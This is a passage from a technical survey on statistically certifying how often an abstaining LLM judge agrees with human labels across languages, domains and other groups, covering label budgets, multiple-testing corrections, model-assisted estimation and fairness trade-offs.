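If a correction rescales an abstaining judge's scores within a domain without changing their order, a separate threshold search in that domain would accept the same cases with or without it. The correction matters when domains share one threshold, because it determines whether a score of 0.90 means the same in each. A bad correction can sharply reduce how many cases pass. For example, with Platt scaling fitted on the other domains, the share of cases above a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 74% to 37%.

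Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave better probabilities before correction, with an average score of 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened their scores in more than half of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one large commercial model in the study, scored 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other domains worsened its score by 0.052, while fitting on 16 labels from the target domain improved it by the same amount. This is only one judge, and it too has been superseded, but the result suggests that better judges gain less from corrections fitted on other domains.

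### Harder cases

Agreement falls steeply on hard cases, though the size of the fall depends on how "hard" is defined. Besides the translated cases, Gureja and colleagues compiled pairs of translations that people had rated from 1 to 6. Each source text had five translations. The easy pairs consisted of the best-rated and worst-rated translations, and the hard pairs consisted of two of the remaining three with similar ratings. There were 100 pairs of each kind for each direction of translation.

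| Direction | GPT-4 Turbo: easy | GPT-4 Turbo: hard | GPT-4o: easy | GPT-4o: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 87.0% | 62.5% | 87.0% | 71.0% |
| English to German | 95.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% | 61.0% |
| Chinese to English | 94.0% | 72.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| English to Chinese | 97.0% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 80.0% |

On average, agreement fell by 22 points for GPT-4 Turbo and by 20 for GPT-4o. With 100 pairs, each figure on the hard side could be off by 8 to 10 points, so the differences between directions are uncertain, but agreement fell in all eight comparisons.

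Some of this drop comes from the human labels. When two translations have similar ratings, another person might well have ranked them the other way round, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the label. Jung and colleagues saw a related pattern, in that their judges abstained more often on cases where people were divided.

A user also can't certify this kind of group, because she would need human ratings of both answers to know whether a new case is hard. Salem and colleagues avoided this by using the model's confidence to define difficulty, but the resulting groups overlap with the threshold. Grouping by domain or language avoids both problems.

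To find difficult articles without human labels, Gupta and Kumar had each judge compare an article's eight summaries in pairs and counted cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the 56 possible triples per article were cycles, depending on the judge, yet a third to a half of the articles had at least one. For Llama 3.1 70B, this is roughly what would happen if cycles fell at random. Its rate of 0.8% means about 0.45 cycles per article, which would put at least one cycle in 36% of articles, and 33% had one. For Mistral Small, random placement would put a cycle in about 90% of articles, but only 50% had one, and a single article had 17. Its inconsistency is concentrated in a few hard articles, which can't be seen from its average rate.

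### Disagreement among accepted judgments

Agreement over all cases can be misleading when a judge abstains. The Dark Current study allows a direct comparison with agreement over accepted cases, because a tie is a kind of abstention. The next table uses the 102 pairs from the smaller test, each shown in both orders, and counts a call as accepted only if the judge chose an answer.

| Judge and prompt | Acceptance rate | Agreement over all calls | Agreement on accepted calls |
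|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 99.5% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 66.7% | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 98.5% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 93.1% | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 94.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 92.6% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The strict prompt lowers Qwen2.5-32B's agreement with humans by 24 points over all calls but raises it by 5 points on accepted calls, because most of the lost matches became ties. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt lowers agreement on both measures.

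The same uncertainty applies to Precise IF. Under the strict prompt, the judge matched the benchmark on 58 of 154 calls, and the other 96 were ties or wrong choices. Agreement on its accepted judgments could therefore be anywhere from 37.7%, if all 96 were wrong choices, to 100%, if all were ties. Users need the split to know whether an agreement guarantee would hold in this subset, but the published count doesn't include it.

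Usami and colleagues report the split only for whole test sets. Gureja and colleagues required judges to choose on every pair, and Fu and Liu required a verdict on every answer. None of these studies measures each group's agreement on accepted judgments, and such figures are rare for LLM judges in general.

A rough estimate can assume that abstention reduces disagreement by the same factor in every group. The worst group's disagreement then stays the same multiple of the average, so if a judge just meets a 10% disagreement target overall, its disagreement in the worst group would be 10% times that multiple.

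| Judge | Groups | Average disagreement | Worst group | Worst group if the average were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 languages | 16.5% | 18.1% (Persian) | 11% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 23 languages | 23.8% | 36.0% (Hebrew) | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Easy and hard translation pairs | 17.8% | 28.9% (hard) | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, neutral prompt | Six RewardBench 2 subsets | 13.8% | 40.9% (Precise IF) | 30% |

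On this assumption, a single guarantee would serve GPT-4 Turbo's users well in every language tested, and Qwen3.5-35B's users badly on Precise IF. The assumption is a strong one, though. Jones and colleagues showed that abstention can widen the gaps between groups, which would make the last column too optimistic. Abstention would instead narrow the gaps if the judge were rightly unsure about its weak group. Researchers who stored their judge's confidence scores could check which happened without collecting more labels.

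## How many human labels each certificate needs

Separate certificates protect the groups where a judge agrees with people less often, but each one requires human labels. Adding groups only modestly increases the number of labels each certificate needs. The gap between the judge's true disagreement rate and the target affects that number far more, and certifying a judge only slightly better than the target may take too many labels to be practical.

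For example, suppose α = 0.10, the total δ of 0.05 is divided equally among the groups, and the user has fixed one threshold per group in advance.

### The minimum per group

A judge that never disagrees with people needs 29 accepted labels to certify a single group. With G groups, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at δ/G, so a group with no disagreements passes when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ/G

| Groups | Accepted labels per group | Total |
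|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 12 | 53 | 636 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 94,000 |

The price per group rises slowly because each agreement multiplies the evidence. If a group's true disagreement rate were exactly 10%, every further agreement would make an unbroken run 10% less likely. Twenty-four more agreements make it about twelve times less likely, which is what the correction for twelve groups demands. Doubling the number of groups always adds about seven labels per group, whether from 12 to 24 or from 500 to 1,000. In other words, the price grows with the logarithm of G:

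n ≈ ln(G/δ) / 0.105

The total number of labels still grows with the number of groups, G, because labels for Finnish questions can't be used to certify agreement on Hindi ones. Going from one group to 100 multiplies the labels needed per certificate by 2.5 and the total by 250.

### What a good but imperfect judge needs

No real judge agrees with people every time. If the true disagreement rate is 5%, a group with 53 accepted labels, the minimum for twelve groups, would pass only 7% of the time. The user needs enough labels for a group to pass despite a few disagreements.

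The calculation has two steps. For n accepted labels, find the largest number of disagreements k that still passes, which is the largest k with

P(Binomial(n, 0.10) ≤ k) ≤ δ/G

The power of the test is the chance that a judge with a true disagreement rate of 5% stays within that limit, P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k). For one group, power first reaches 80% at 179 accepted labels, with up to 11 disagreements allowed. For twelve groups, it first reaches 80% at 343 labels each, with up to 20 disagreements allowed.

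A common shortcut replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one. If d is the true disagreement rate,

n ≈ [(z₁√(α(1 − α)) + z₂√(d(1 − d))) / (α − d)]²

Here z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing, and z₁ is 1.64 for one group and 2.64 for twelve. The formula gives 183 and 380 labels. For twelve groups, 343 labels are enough by the exact calculation, but 380 is a better number to plan with because a user can't control exactly how many cases her judge will accept. Each extra label slightly lowers the chance of passing until one more disagreement is allowed, so the chance is only about 75% at 355 labels and stays above 80% only from 381 on.

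The next table gives the smallest number of accepted labels needed for at least an 80% chance of passing. The figures for 7% and above are approximate.

| True disagreement rate | One group | Each of 12 groups | All 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 53 | 636 |
| 3% | 76 | 155 | 1,860 |
| 5% | 179 | 343 | 4,116 |
| 7% | 550 | 1,080 | 13,000 |
| 8% | 1,300 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 9% | 5,300 | 10,500 | 126,000 |

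The number of labels needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches 10%, because the test has to tell the two apart. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap between the true rate and 10% takes four times as many. A true rate of 8% requires 1,300 labels, while 9% requires 5,300. Dividing δ among twelve groups only about doubles the labels each group needs.

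The user can widen the gap between the disagreement rate and the certified limit by choosing a stricter threshold. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of a group's cases at a loose threshold, with 7% disagreement, and 30% at a strict one, with 3% disagreement. With twelve groups, the loose threshold takes about 1,800 labelled cases per group (1,080 accepted cases divided by 0.6). The strict one takes about 520, but the judge then decides half as many cases.

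These counts are slightly too low, because the threshold search has to pass every stricter threshold before it reaches the one the user wants. They also give each group only its own 80% chance of passing, so twelve independent groups would all pass only 7% of the time. For an 80% chance that all twelve pass, each needs about 610 accepted labels.

*CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs in code. To validate its LLM judge, people labelled six sets of 100 cases, and the judge matched the majority label on 556 of the 600. If the cases are independent, that is enough to certify a 10% disagreement target, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would do at least that well only about 1.5% of the time. But none of the six sets could pass separately, even if each used the full δ. The best set had 95 matches, and a judge with a true disagreement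 rate of 10% would do at least that well 5.8% of the time.

### From accepted labels to labels collected

Only cases the judge accepts count toward a certificate. If the user labels cases before choosing a confidence threshold, the total number of labels she needs is the required number of accepted cases divided by the acceptance rate. If she fixes the threshold first, she can label only the cases that meet it, but then she can't try a looser one. Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration labels on TL;DR, of which about 280 were for accepted cases. Split equally among twelve groups, that is about 23 each, less than half the minimum of 53.

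The sampling method can matter even more. Suppose one language makes up 2% of traffic and the judge accepts half of its cases. About one in every 100 cases is then an accepted case in that language. Getting 380 accepted cases takes about 38,000 human labels if the cases are drawn at random from all traffic, but only about 760 if they are drawn from that language alone. About 38,000 cases must still pass through the system to yield 760 in that language, but a language detector can pick those out, so people need to label only the 760. Twelve such groups, sampled this way, would take 9,120 labels.

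A representative sample can fill groups unevenly. The twelve survey groups in Rafe and Das have between 32 and 355 calibration cases each. If these were the labels for an AI judge, three groups would have fewer than the 53 needed for a certificate, even if the judge accepted every case and never disagreed with people. Only the largest group would have the 343 labels needed for an 80% chance of a certificate at a true disagreement rate of 5%.

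### Weighting the groups back together

Choosing in advance how many cases to draw from each group is called *stratified sampling*. The combined sample no longer looks like the traffic, so an overall disagreement rate has to weight each group by its share of the accepted judgments. If W is a group's share of traffic, a its acceptance rate and d its disagreement rate, then

D = (W₁a₁d₁ + … + W_G a_G d_G) / (W₁a₁ + … + W_G a_G)

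Suppose a user labels 760 cases in each of two languages, one with 98% of traffic and the other with 2%. In the large language, the judge accepts 456 cases and disagrees with people on 18 of them. In the small one, it accepts 380 and disagrees on 34. Adding the counts gives 52 disagreements in 836 cases, or 6.2%. Weighting by traffic gives 4.0%, because the small language contributes under 2% of the accepted judgments in real traffic.

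The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply directly to this weighted rate, because the rate is no longer a simple count out of n. A user who has an upper bound for every group can average those bounds with the same weights. The result bounds the overall rate if the group bounds hold simultaneously and the weights are correct. Labels from the small language add almost nothing to the precision of the overall estimate, but the user needs them for that language's own certificate.

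The same idea can be applied within a group, using the judge's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted cases into ten bins by an automatic score, drew labels from each bin in proportion to its size and weighted the averages back together. They used datasets with complete human labels but revealed only the labels each method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true answer. On three datasets of human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the bins than with them.

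Sampling from bins helps much less with a certificate than with estimating average human preference, because human preference varies a lot and disagreements among accepted judgments are rare. If half of the accepted judgments have a 1% disagreement rate and half have 9%, drawing equally from both halves lowers the variance of the count by only about 3%. The exact test is still valid for such a sample, by a 1956 theorem of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.

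A more ambitious design, Neyman allocation, puts more labels where human verdicts vary most. The user doesn't know this variation in advance and has to estimate it from the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues tried this on 19 question-answering systems, and the error fell for 13 of them. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, although people had approved only 77% of the answers in it. Such a cut removes labels that could reveal the judge's confident errors.

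When Liu and colleagues estimated the variation from a first batch of human labels, used it to allocate the rest, and then pooled all the labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Users can rely on a first batch to decide how to allocate the rest, but they should compute the certificate only from labels that didn't inform that decision.

### Spending δ more carefully

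Dividing δ equally among the groups makes each test stricter than necessary if most groups pass. Two alternatives keep the finite-sample guarantee and need no extra labels. Holm's procedure relaxes the test as groups pass. The other procedure tests the groups in a fixed order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction for the same reason that the threshold search needs none.

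An invented example shows how they differ. Each of its twelve groups has 343 accepted labels and a true disagreement rate of 5%. The last column replaces one group with a bad one that never passes and is equally likely to be at any position in the order.

| Method | Chance that all 12 pass | Good groups certified when one of the 12 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 7% | 8.8 of 11 |
| Holm | 57% | 9.8 of 11 |
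| Fixed order | 61% | 4.6 of 11 |

Holm's procedure is the best default, since it does almost as well as the fixed order when every group is good and much better when one is not. A fixed order makes sense when the user has good evidence of which groups are safest, for example from an earlier round of labels. She has to choose the order before seeing the calibration labels.

*Learn then Test* includes a more flexible scheme, *sequential graphical testing*, which Frank Bretz and colleagues developed. The user divides δ among the groups and decides in advance where each group's share goes if that group passes. For example, half of δ could go to English and half to Spanish. The English share would then pass to German and on to Dutch, and the Spanish share to Portuguese and on to Italian. If German fails, Dutch is not tested, but Portuguese and Italian are unaffected. The guarantee has the same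 finite-sample form, with the same condition as Holm's procedure when the user searches over several thresholds for a group.

A user who only wants to claim that every group meets the target can use even fewer labels. She tests each of the twelve groups at the full δ and makes the claim only if they all pass. A false claim requires a group that misses the target to pass its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For an 80% chance that all twelve pass, she needs about 380 accepted labels per group, compared with 610 under Bonferroni. But if even one group fails, she gets no certificates for any of them.

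### Adding labels from a model

Models can label thousands of cases at little cost. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many model labels, and uses the cases that have both to correct the model's bias. For a disagreement rate, let e be 1 if the judge and the human label differ and 0 otherwise, and let m be a model's prediction of e. With n human-labelled cases and N cases that only the model has labelled, the estimate is

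(λ/N) Σ mⱼ + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − λmᵢ)

The first sum runs over the model-labelled cases and the second over the human-labelled ones. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, even if the model is badly biased, because the bias appears in both sums and cancels. When λ is 0, the estimate does not use the model's labels.

The predicted disagreement m can't come from an abstaining judge's own verdicts, because the judge always agrees with itself and m would be zero on every case. It has to come from a second model or from the judge's confidence score.

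Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the human labels are worth after this correction. If ρ is the correlation between the human and model labels, and N now counts all the cases the model has labelled, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels without the model. At ρ² = 0.4, the gain is about 1.5 times in practice. Arawjo recommends at least that level and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

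Disagreements among accepted judgments are hard to predict that well. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and a second model flags 5% of the accepted cases, half of them correctly. Then ρ² is about 0.22, and even with unlimited model labels and the best choice of λ, each human label is worth only about 1.3 human labels used alone. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the human labels alone, because the second model's false alarms and missed disagreements add more noise than its correct flags remove.

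Fisch, Maynez and colleagues present a stratified version of prediction-powered inference in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They draw human and AI labels separately from each group, choose a separate λ for each group, and combine the results in a weighted average. They prove that, in large samples, the variance of the estimated average is no higher than without stratification. The method tightens the interval for the overall average when the model is more reliable in some domains than in others, but a certificate for one language still depends on the human labels in that language.

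Liu and colleagues found that the correction and the stratified sample largely use the same information. Without score bins, a linear correction cut the mean squared error on preference data by 5% to 38%. With samples drawn from ten score bins, even the best possible linear correction within the bins cut the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% across their main tests. This favours stratified sampling without the correction for overall estimates.

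### Which of these keep the guarantee

The intervals in Fisch and colleagues are valid only as the number of labels grows without limit. The same is true of the standard result that a well-chosen λ never does worse than human labels alone, and other researchers have found that the method can do worse with small samples. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. In his simulations, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the chosen level, which is useful evidence but not a proof. The tests also assume that the human-labelled cases are a random sample, so a user can't choose the ones where the judge looked unsure.

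Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a target. They use the human labels only to estimate how often the judge catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. They then adjust the target to match what an imperfect judge would report and test a large set of the judge's labels against it. They describe the guarantee as valid in finite samples, but the cut-off uses a normal quantile and estimated variances, which are approximations when there are few labelled failures.

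It can also increase the number of human labels needed, as they acknowledge. The test can be applied to the 343 accepted labels from the earlier example, about 34 of which would be disagreements if the true rate were 10%. A second model that catches half of the disagreements and flags 2.6% of the agreements gives an estimate with 2.4 times the variance of the human labels alone. If it catches 90% of the disagreements and flags 5% of the agreements, the variance falls by only about a fifth.

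Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, keep a guarantee with an α and a δ that holds at any sample size, however poor the model's labels are. They run the same kind of threshold search as *Trust or Escalate* and compute the upper bound from the corrected estimate. They mention subgroups as a case where labels are scarce. In tests on image classification and on stopping a language model early as it reads a text, their method tended to be less cautious and less variable, mainly when the model's labels were reasonably accurate.

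The corrected values can be −1, 0 or 1, so the Clopper–Pearson bound for counts no longer applies directly, and more general bounds can be far looser. With an observed disagreement rate of 5%, certifying a 10% target at δ = 0.05 takes 600 labels with Hoeffding's inequality, one of the general bounds Einbinder and colleagues list, but about 100 with Clopper–Pearson. Einbinder and colleagues use sharper bounds and a special procedure for yes-or-no losses, but they note that finite-sample intervals of this kind are often overly conservative. For a group with a few hundred labels and a 5% disagreement rate, a looser bound could easily cancel a gain of 1.3 times.

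### Several annotators per case

The counts so far are for labelled cases, and a case may need labels from more than one person. All three *CheckerBench* annotators labelled every case, so its 600 cases took 1,800 human labels. At the same rate, the 760 cases for the 2% language would take 2,280 labels. At two minutes per label, that is 76 hours, or about 25 hours for each of three people who know the language and the subject.

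Using one annotator per case doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed, because the extra labelling mistakes push the measured disagreement rate closer to the target. The table shows how many labels are needed for an 80% chance of certifying a single group, assuming the judge is wrong on 3% of its accepted judgments and people make mistakes independently of the judge and of one another.

| Annotator's error rate | Annotators per case | Measured disagreement | Accepted cases needed | Human labels needed |
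|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 7.7% | about 960 | about 960 |
| 5% | 3 | 3.7% | 103 | 309 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.9% | 116 | 116 |
| 1% | 3 | 3.0% | 76 | 228 |

With careful annotators, one per case is enough. If annotators make errors 5% of the time, using three per case takes a third as many labels in total as using one, because the majority label moves the measured agreement rate further from the target. For a scarce language, a small pilot that measures how often annotators agree with one another could therefore save more labels than any of the statistical methods above. The annotators' mistakes must be independent, because if all three misread the same ambiguous instruction, the majority label will be wrong too.

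Labels also count for less when the cases are related. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how language models yield to users' false medical claims, checked its judge on 480 cases, with 48 built around each medical question. Its planning formula divides the number of cases by a *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of cases per question and r is the correlation of the judge's agreement within a question. If r were as low as 0.05, the design effect would be 3.35, and 480 cases would be worth about 143 independent ones. The exact binomial test assumes independent cases, so it would claim more confidence than the labels support. Scarce languages are prone to this problem, because it is tempting to translate a few questions and collect many answers to each. Labelling one answer per question avoids it, but then 760 labels take 760 different questions in the language.

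## Which groups to certify, and what should be equal across them

Few users can afford labels for every group, so someone has to choose which groups to certify. They also have to choose what should be equal across those groups. An agreement target doesn't limit how often the judge abstains, so a judge can meet the target in a group by abstaining on nearly every case.

### Equal agreement, unequal service

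Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE separately on three benchmarks, so their work illustrates equal agreement in practice. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated judge, with a 10% target.

| Benchmark | Agreement without abstention | Acceptance rate | Disagreement among accepted judgments | Cases left to people, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.8% | 24.6% | 9.7% | 754 |
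| Chatbot Arena | 76.6% | 43.0% | 9.9% | 570 |
| RewardBench | 80.7% | 59.4% | 9.9% | 406 |

Disagreement is almost identical on the three benchmarks, but the judge decides 2.4 times as many cases on RewardBench as on MT-Bench. The gap remains with a stronger judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which accepted 98.3% of RewardBench cases and 50.2% of MT-Bench cases.

Suppose these were three languages, each with 1,000 cases a week and enough reviewers for 500. In the RewardBench-like language, the reviewers clear every case the judge sends them. In the MT-Bench-like language, they fall 254 cases behind every week, and after ten weeks a new case sent for review waits about five weeks for a verdict. In a language with no certificate, they fall 500 behind every week, and the wait after ten weeks is ten weeks.

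If there are enough reviewers, low acceptance does not harm a community, because its members get human verdicts, which the judge is meant to match. But reviewers are often hard to find in the languages where a judge does badly.

Some users don't send abstentions to anyone, such as a developer who builds training data from the accepted judgments and loses the rest. If the three languages have equal traffic, the MT-Bench-like language supplies 19% of the accepted judgments and the RewardBench-like language 47%, so the next model gets the least training data from the language where the judge was weakest.

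One proposed measure of this is the *deferral gap*, the difference between groups in the share of cases that a model hands over to another process. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the measure to Tasar (2025). In the table, the gap between MT-Bench and RewardBench is 35 points.

Calibrating each group separately can send more of a group's cases to people. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. With one threshold for everyone and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true answer for only 82% of adults over 60. Separate calibration brought every group up to the target, but it made the sets larger for adults over 60, and the researchers counted a set with both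 possible answers as a deferral.

### The trials behind equal set size

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether equal set coverage helps the people it is meant to help. They recruited 600 participants online, 200 for each of three classification tasks, and randomly split each 200 into four arms of 50. One arm had no help, and the other three saw prediction sets from a single threshold, from a separate threshold for each group, or from a method that fixes the average set size. Each participant did 20 practice trials and 50 real ones, which gave 30,000 real responses. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

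For each group, they estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. They then divided the largest estimate by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally. The groups are based on the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not on the participants.

| Task | Groups | Ratio, single threshold | Ratio, separate thresholds | Set-size gap, single threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds |
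|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph (20 options) | Four age groups | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Occupation from a biography (10 options) | Women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Emotion from a voice recording (8 options) | Women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. On the photographs, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

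Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. Equalizing coverage enlarges the sets for the hard group and shrinks them for the easy one. People do best with a set of one label, so this helps the easy group and hurts the hard one. They recommend equalizing either the average set size or the frequency of single-label sets. A judge that can abstain gives a verdict when its set has one label, so the second recommendation means equalizing acceptance rates across groups.

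The biographies in their data are an exception. There, the method that fixes the average set size had the smallest gap in set size of the three methods, 0.01 labels, but also the largest ratio, 1.34, so nearly equal set sizes didn't produce equal benefit.

Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Cresswell's, extended the comparison to four tasks and five methods, with language models in place of the participants. In all four tasks, benefits were less equal under methods with a smaller coverage gap and more equal under methods with a smaller set-size gap. They advise against calibrating by protected group and prefer to calibrate by clusters of similarly difficult labels. On all three shared tasks, the single and separate thresholds ranked in the same order with models as with people, but the differences in benefit between groups were not similar in size. On the voice recordings, separate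 thresholds gave one group 28% more benefit than the other with people and 79% more with a model. Liu and colleagues present using models in place of people as a cheap first check before human studies.

In both studies, people saw a prediction set and then decided for themselves. Nobody checks an abstaining judge's accepted verdicts, so errors in them go uncorrected. Equal agreement across groups is therefore more important for a judge than equal coverage was in these trials.

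### The defence of equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) make the case for equal coverage in *With Malice Towards None*. They predicted how much medical care 15,656 Americans used, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With a single threshold, the intervals covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people, and were the same width for both groups. Calibrating separately for each group brought both rates within half a point of 90% and made the intervals for white people about 9% wider.

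Romano and colleagues accept that one might call the unequal widths unfair. They argue that the widths reflect a real difference in how uncertain the model's predictions are for each group, and that hiding the difference would remove the reason to fix it. A decision-maker who sees wide intervals for one group can collect more data on it, measure better features or improve the model. Romano and colleagues also want to keep the statistical estimate separate from the policy decision that uses it.

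The argument carries over well to judges, because equalizing acceptance would mean either more disagreements on MT-Bench or more human review on RewardBench. At a 15% target, SCOPE with Qwen2.5-7B accepted 55.6% of MT-Bench cases, still a little below its RewardBench rate at 10%. Per 1,000 MT-Bench cases, raising the target from 10% to 15% adds 310 verdicts and about 59 disagreements, so people would disagree with nearly one in five of the added verdicts. The user could instead tighten the RewardBench threshold until the judge accepts only a quarter of cases, as it does on MT-Bench at the 10% target, but that would send about 350 more RewardBench cases per 1,000 to people without helping anyone on MT-Bench.

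Other kinds of equality also conflict with equal agreement. In the heart-attack study, a single threshold detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Separate thresholds for women and men cut the gap in detection from an average of 12.8 points to 1.3, but widened the gap in how often a positive prediction was correct from 3.8 points to 7.0. How often a positive prediction is correct is the counterpart of agreement on accepted judgments.

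*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same true label, and concludes that this is generally incompatible with equal overall coverage across groups. For example, suppose coverage is 95% for correct answers and 85% for incorrect ones, in both Hindi and English. If 80% of the English answers and 40% of the Hindi answers are correct, overall coverage is 93% in English and 89% in Hindi.

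A gap in acceptance rates can also come from the mix of cases. In this invented example, the judge accepts a higher share of Hindi than English cases in both task types, but a lower share overall.

| Language | Acceptance, chat | Acceptance, coding | Coding's share of cases | Acceptance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85% | 45% | 80% | 53% |
| English | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, found such reversals in prediction-set sizes for women and men. They counted the combinations of occupation and coverage level in which the gap between women and men ran opposite to the overall gap. On a set of biographies, weighting the two groups so that the classifier's outputs were distributed alike cut the count from 20 to 2. In the invented example, giving both languages an even mix of chat and coding would put Hindi ahead, at 65% against 60%. The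 developer can conclude that coding needs work rather than Hindi, but Hindi speakers still wait longer.

### Who names the groups

The people who rely on a certificate rarely choose its groups, and a platform that chooses them after seeing the labels can certify groups that miss the target. Suppose it tags cases with 200 topics and has 30 accepted labels for each, and the judge disagrees with people on 12% of cases in every topic. By chance, about four topics will have no disagreements in their labels. Each of these passes a 10% target at δ = 0.05, which takes at least 29 labels, so the platform can advertise about four false certificates. The Bonferroni correction has to count all 200 topics the platform examined, which raises the minimum from 29 accepted labels to 79.

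Groups based on the judge's own confidence, like the difficulty levels that Salem and colleagues used, don't depend on the labels, but they can hide the errors that matter most. If the judge is confidently wrong about Hindi questions, those questions land in the "easy" group. Suppose Hindi questions make up a tenth of the easy cases and have 40% disagreement, while the rest have 2%. The easy group then has 5.8% disagreement and passes. Updating the judge also changes which cases count as easy, so the old certificate no longer describes the current easy group.

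Grouping by language or topic also carries a risk, because a detector has to assign the group and it makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 verdicts on Danish cases. The detector tags 900 of them as Danish, and the judge disagrees with people on 8% of those. It tags the other 100, mostly short messages, as Norwegian, and the judge disagrees with people on 35% of those. Danish speakers get 107 disagreements in 1,000 verdicts, or 10.7%, even if the certificates for "tagged Danish" and "tagged Norwegian" both hold at 10%.

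The calibration cases must also go through the same detector as new cases. If people sorted the calibration cases by hand, the certificate doesn't hold even for the group the detector tags. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) suggests a way to handle doubtful cases. It predicts a missing demographic attribute, builds a conformal set of possible values, and treats a case as certain only if the set has exactly one value. A platform could do the same with languages, then send messages with two possible languages to a person or certify them as a separate group.

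Some groups also raise a legal question, because the law sometimes bars a decision-maker from using a protected attribute, as Romano and colleagues note. US law protects national origin, which language often tracks. Romano and colleagues argue that ignoring a protected attribute doesn't prevent discrimination and that equal treatment may require using it. The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues supports this argument. Deleting sex from a fitted model still left a detection gap of 4.3 points between women and men, down from 12.8, because other variables carried much of the same information. Separate thresholds for women and men reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

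### A failing group inside a certified one

A certificate for a group guarantees an average over everyone in it. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's occupation from a biography and calibrated it separately for women and men, with a 90% coverage target for each. Set coverage for women and men still differed by 16.1 points in the occupation with the widest gap. The widest gaps in three other tests, on census and time-use data, ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points.

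Their method narrows these gaps without splitting the calibration data further.

1. On one part of the labels, find which of the two groups has higher coverage in each occupation.
2. Shift the scores so that coverage falls for that group and rises for the other, and reset the two group thresholds to keep overall coverage the same.
3. Reject any shift that costs a better-covered group more than one point of coverage in any occupation, lowers coverage for a worse-covered group or widens any gap.
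4. Freeze the adjusted score and recalibrate the thresholds for women and men on labels that played no part in choosing it.

This cut the widest gap on the biographies from 16.1 points to 9.0, and the sets grew by only about 0.01 labels on average. Where the initial gap was 1.0 point, it rose to 1.3. The guarantee still covers only women as a whole and men as a whole, and the user has to list the occupations in advance.

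These rules also limit what any method can do. Women's coverage is a weighted average over occupations, so a gain for women in one occupation requires a loss in another. Suppose women have the higher coverage in occupations that employ half of them, and may lose one point there. The gap can then close by up to 26 points in an occupation that employs 2% of women, but by at most 3.5 points in one that employs 20%.

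Other methods look for failing groups that nobody has identified in advance. Cresswell and colleagues mention one by Zhou and Sesia (2024), which finds under-covered groups from the data and enlarges their prediction sets. The patching algorithm for multicalibration searches a list of candidate groups, which can be very long. A user can also search by hand, sorting the disagreements by topic, language and length and reading those in the worst groups.

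A group found in this way will look worse than it is. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 8% of cases in every one of the 200 topics, again with 30 accepted labels each. There is about an 81% chance that at least one topic shows seven or more disagreements, a rate of at least 23%. That topic is no worse than the others, and its rate on new labels would probably be around 8%.

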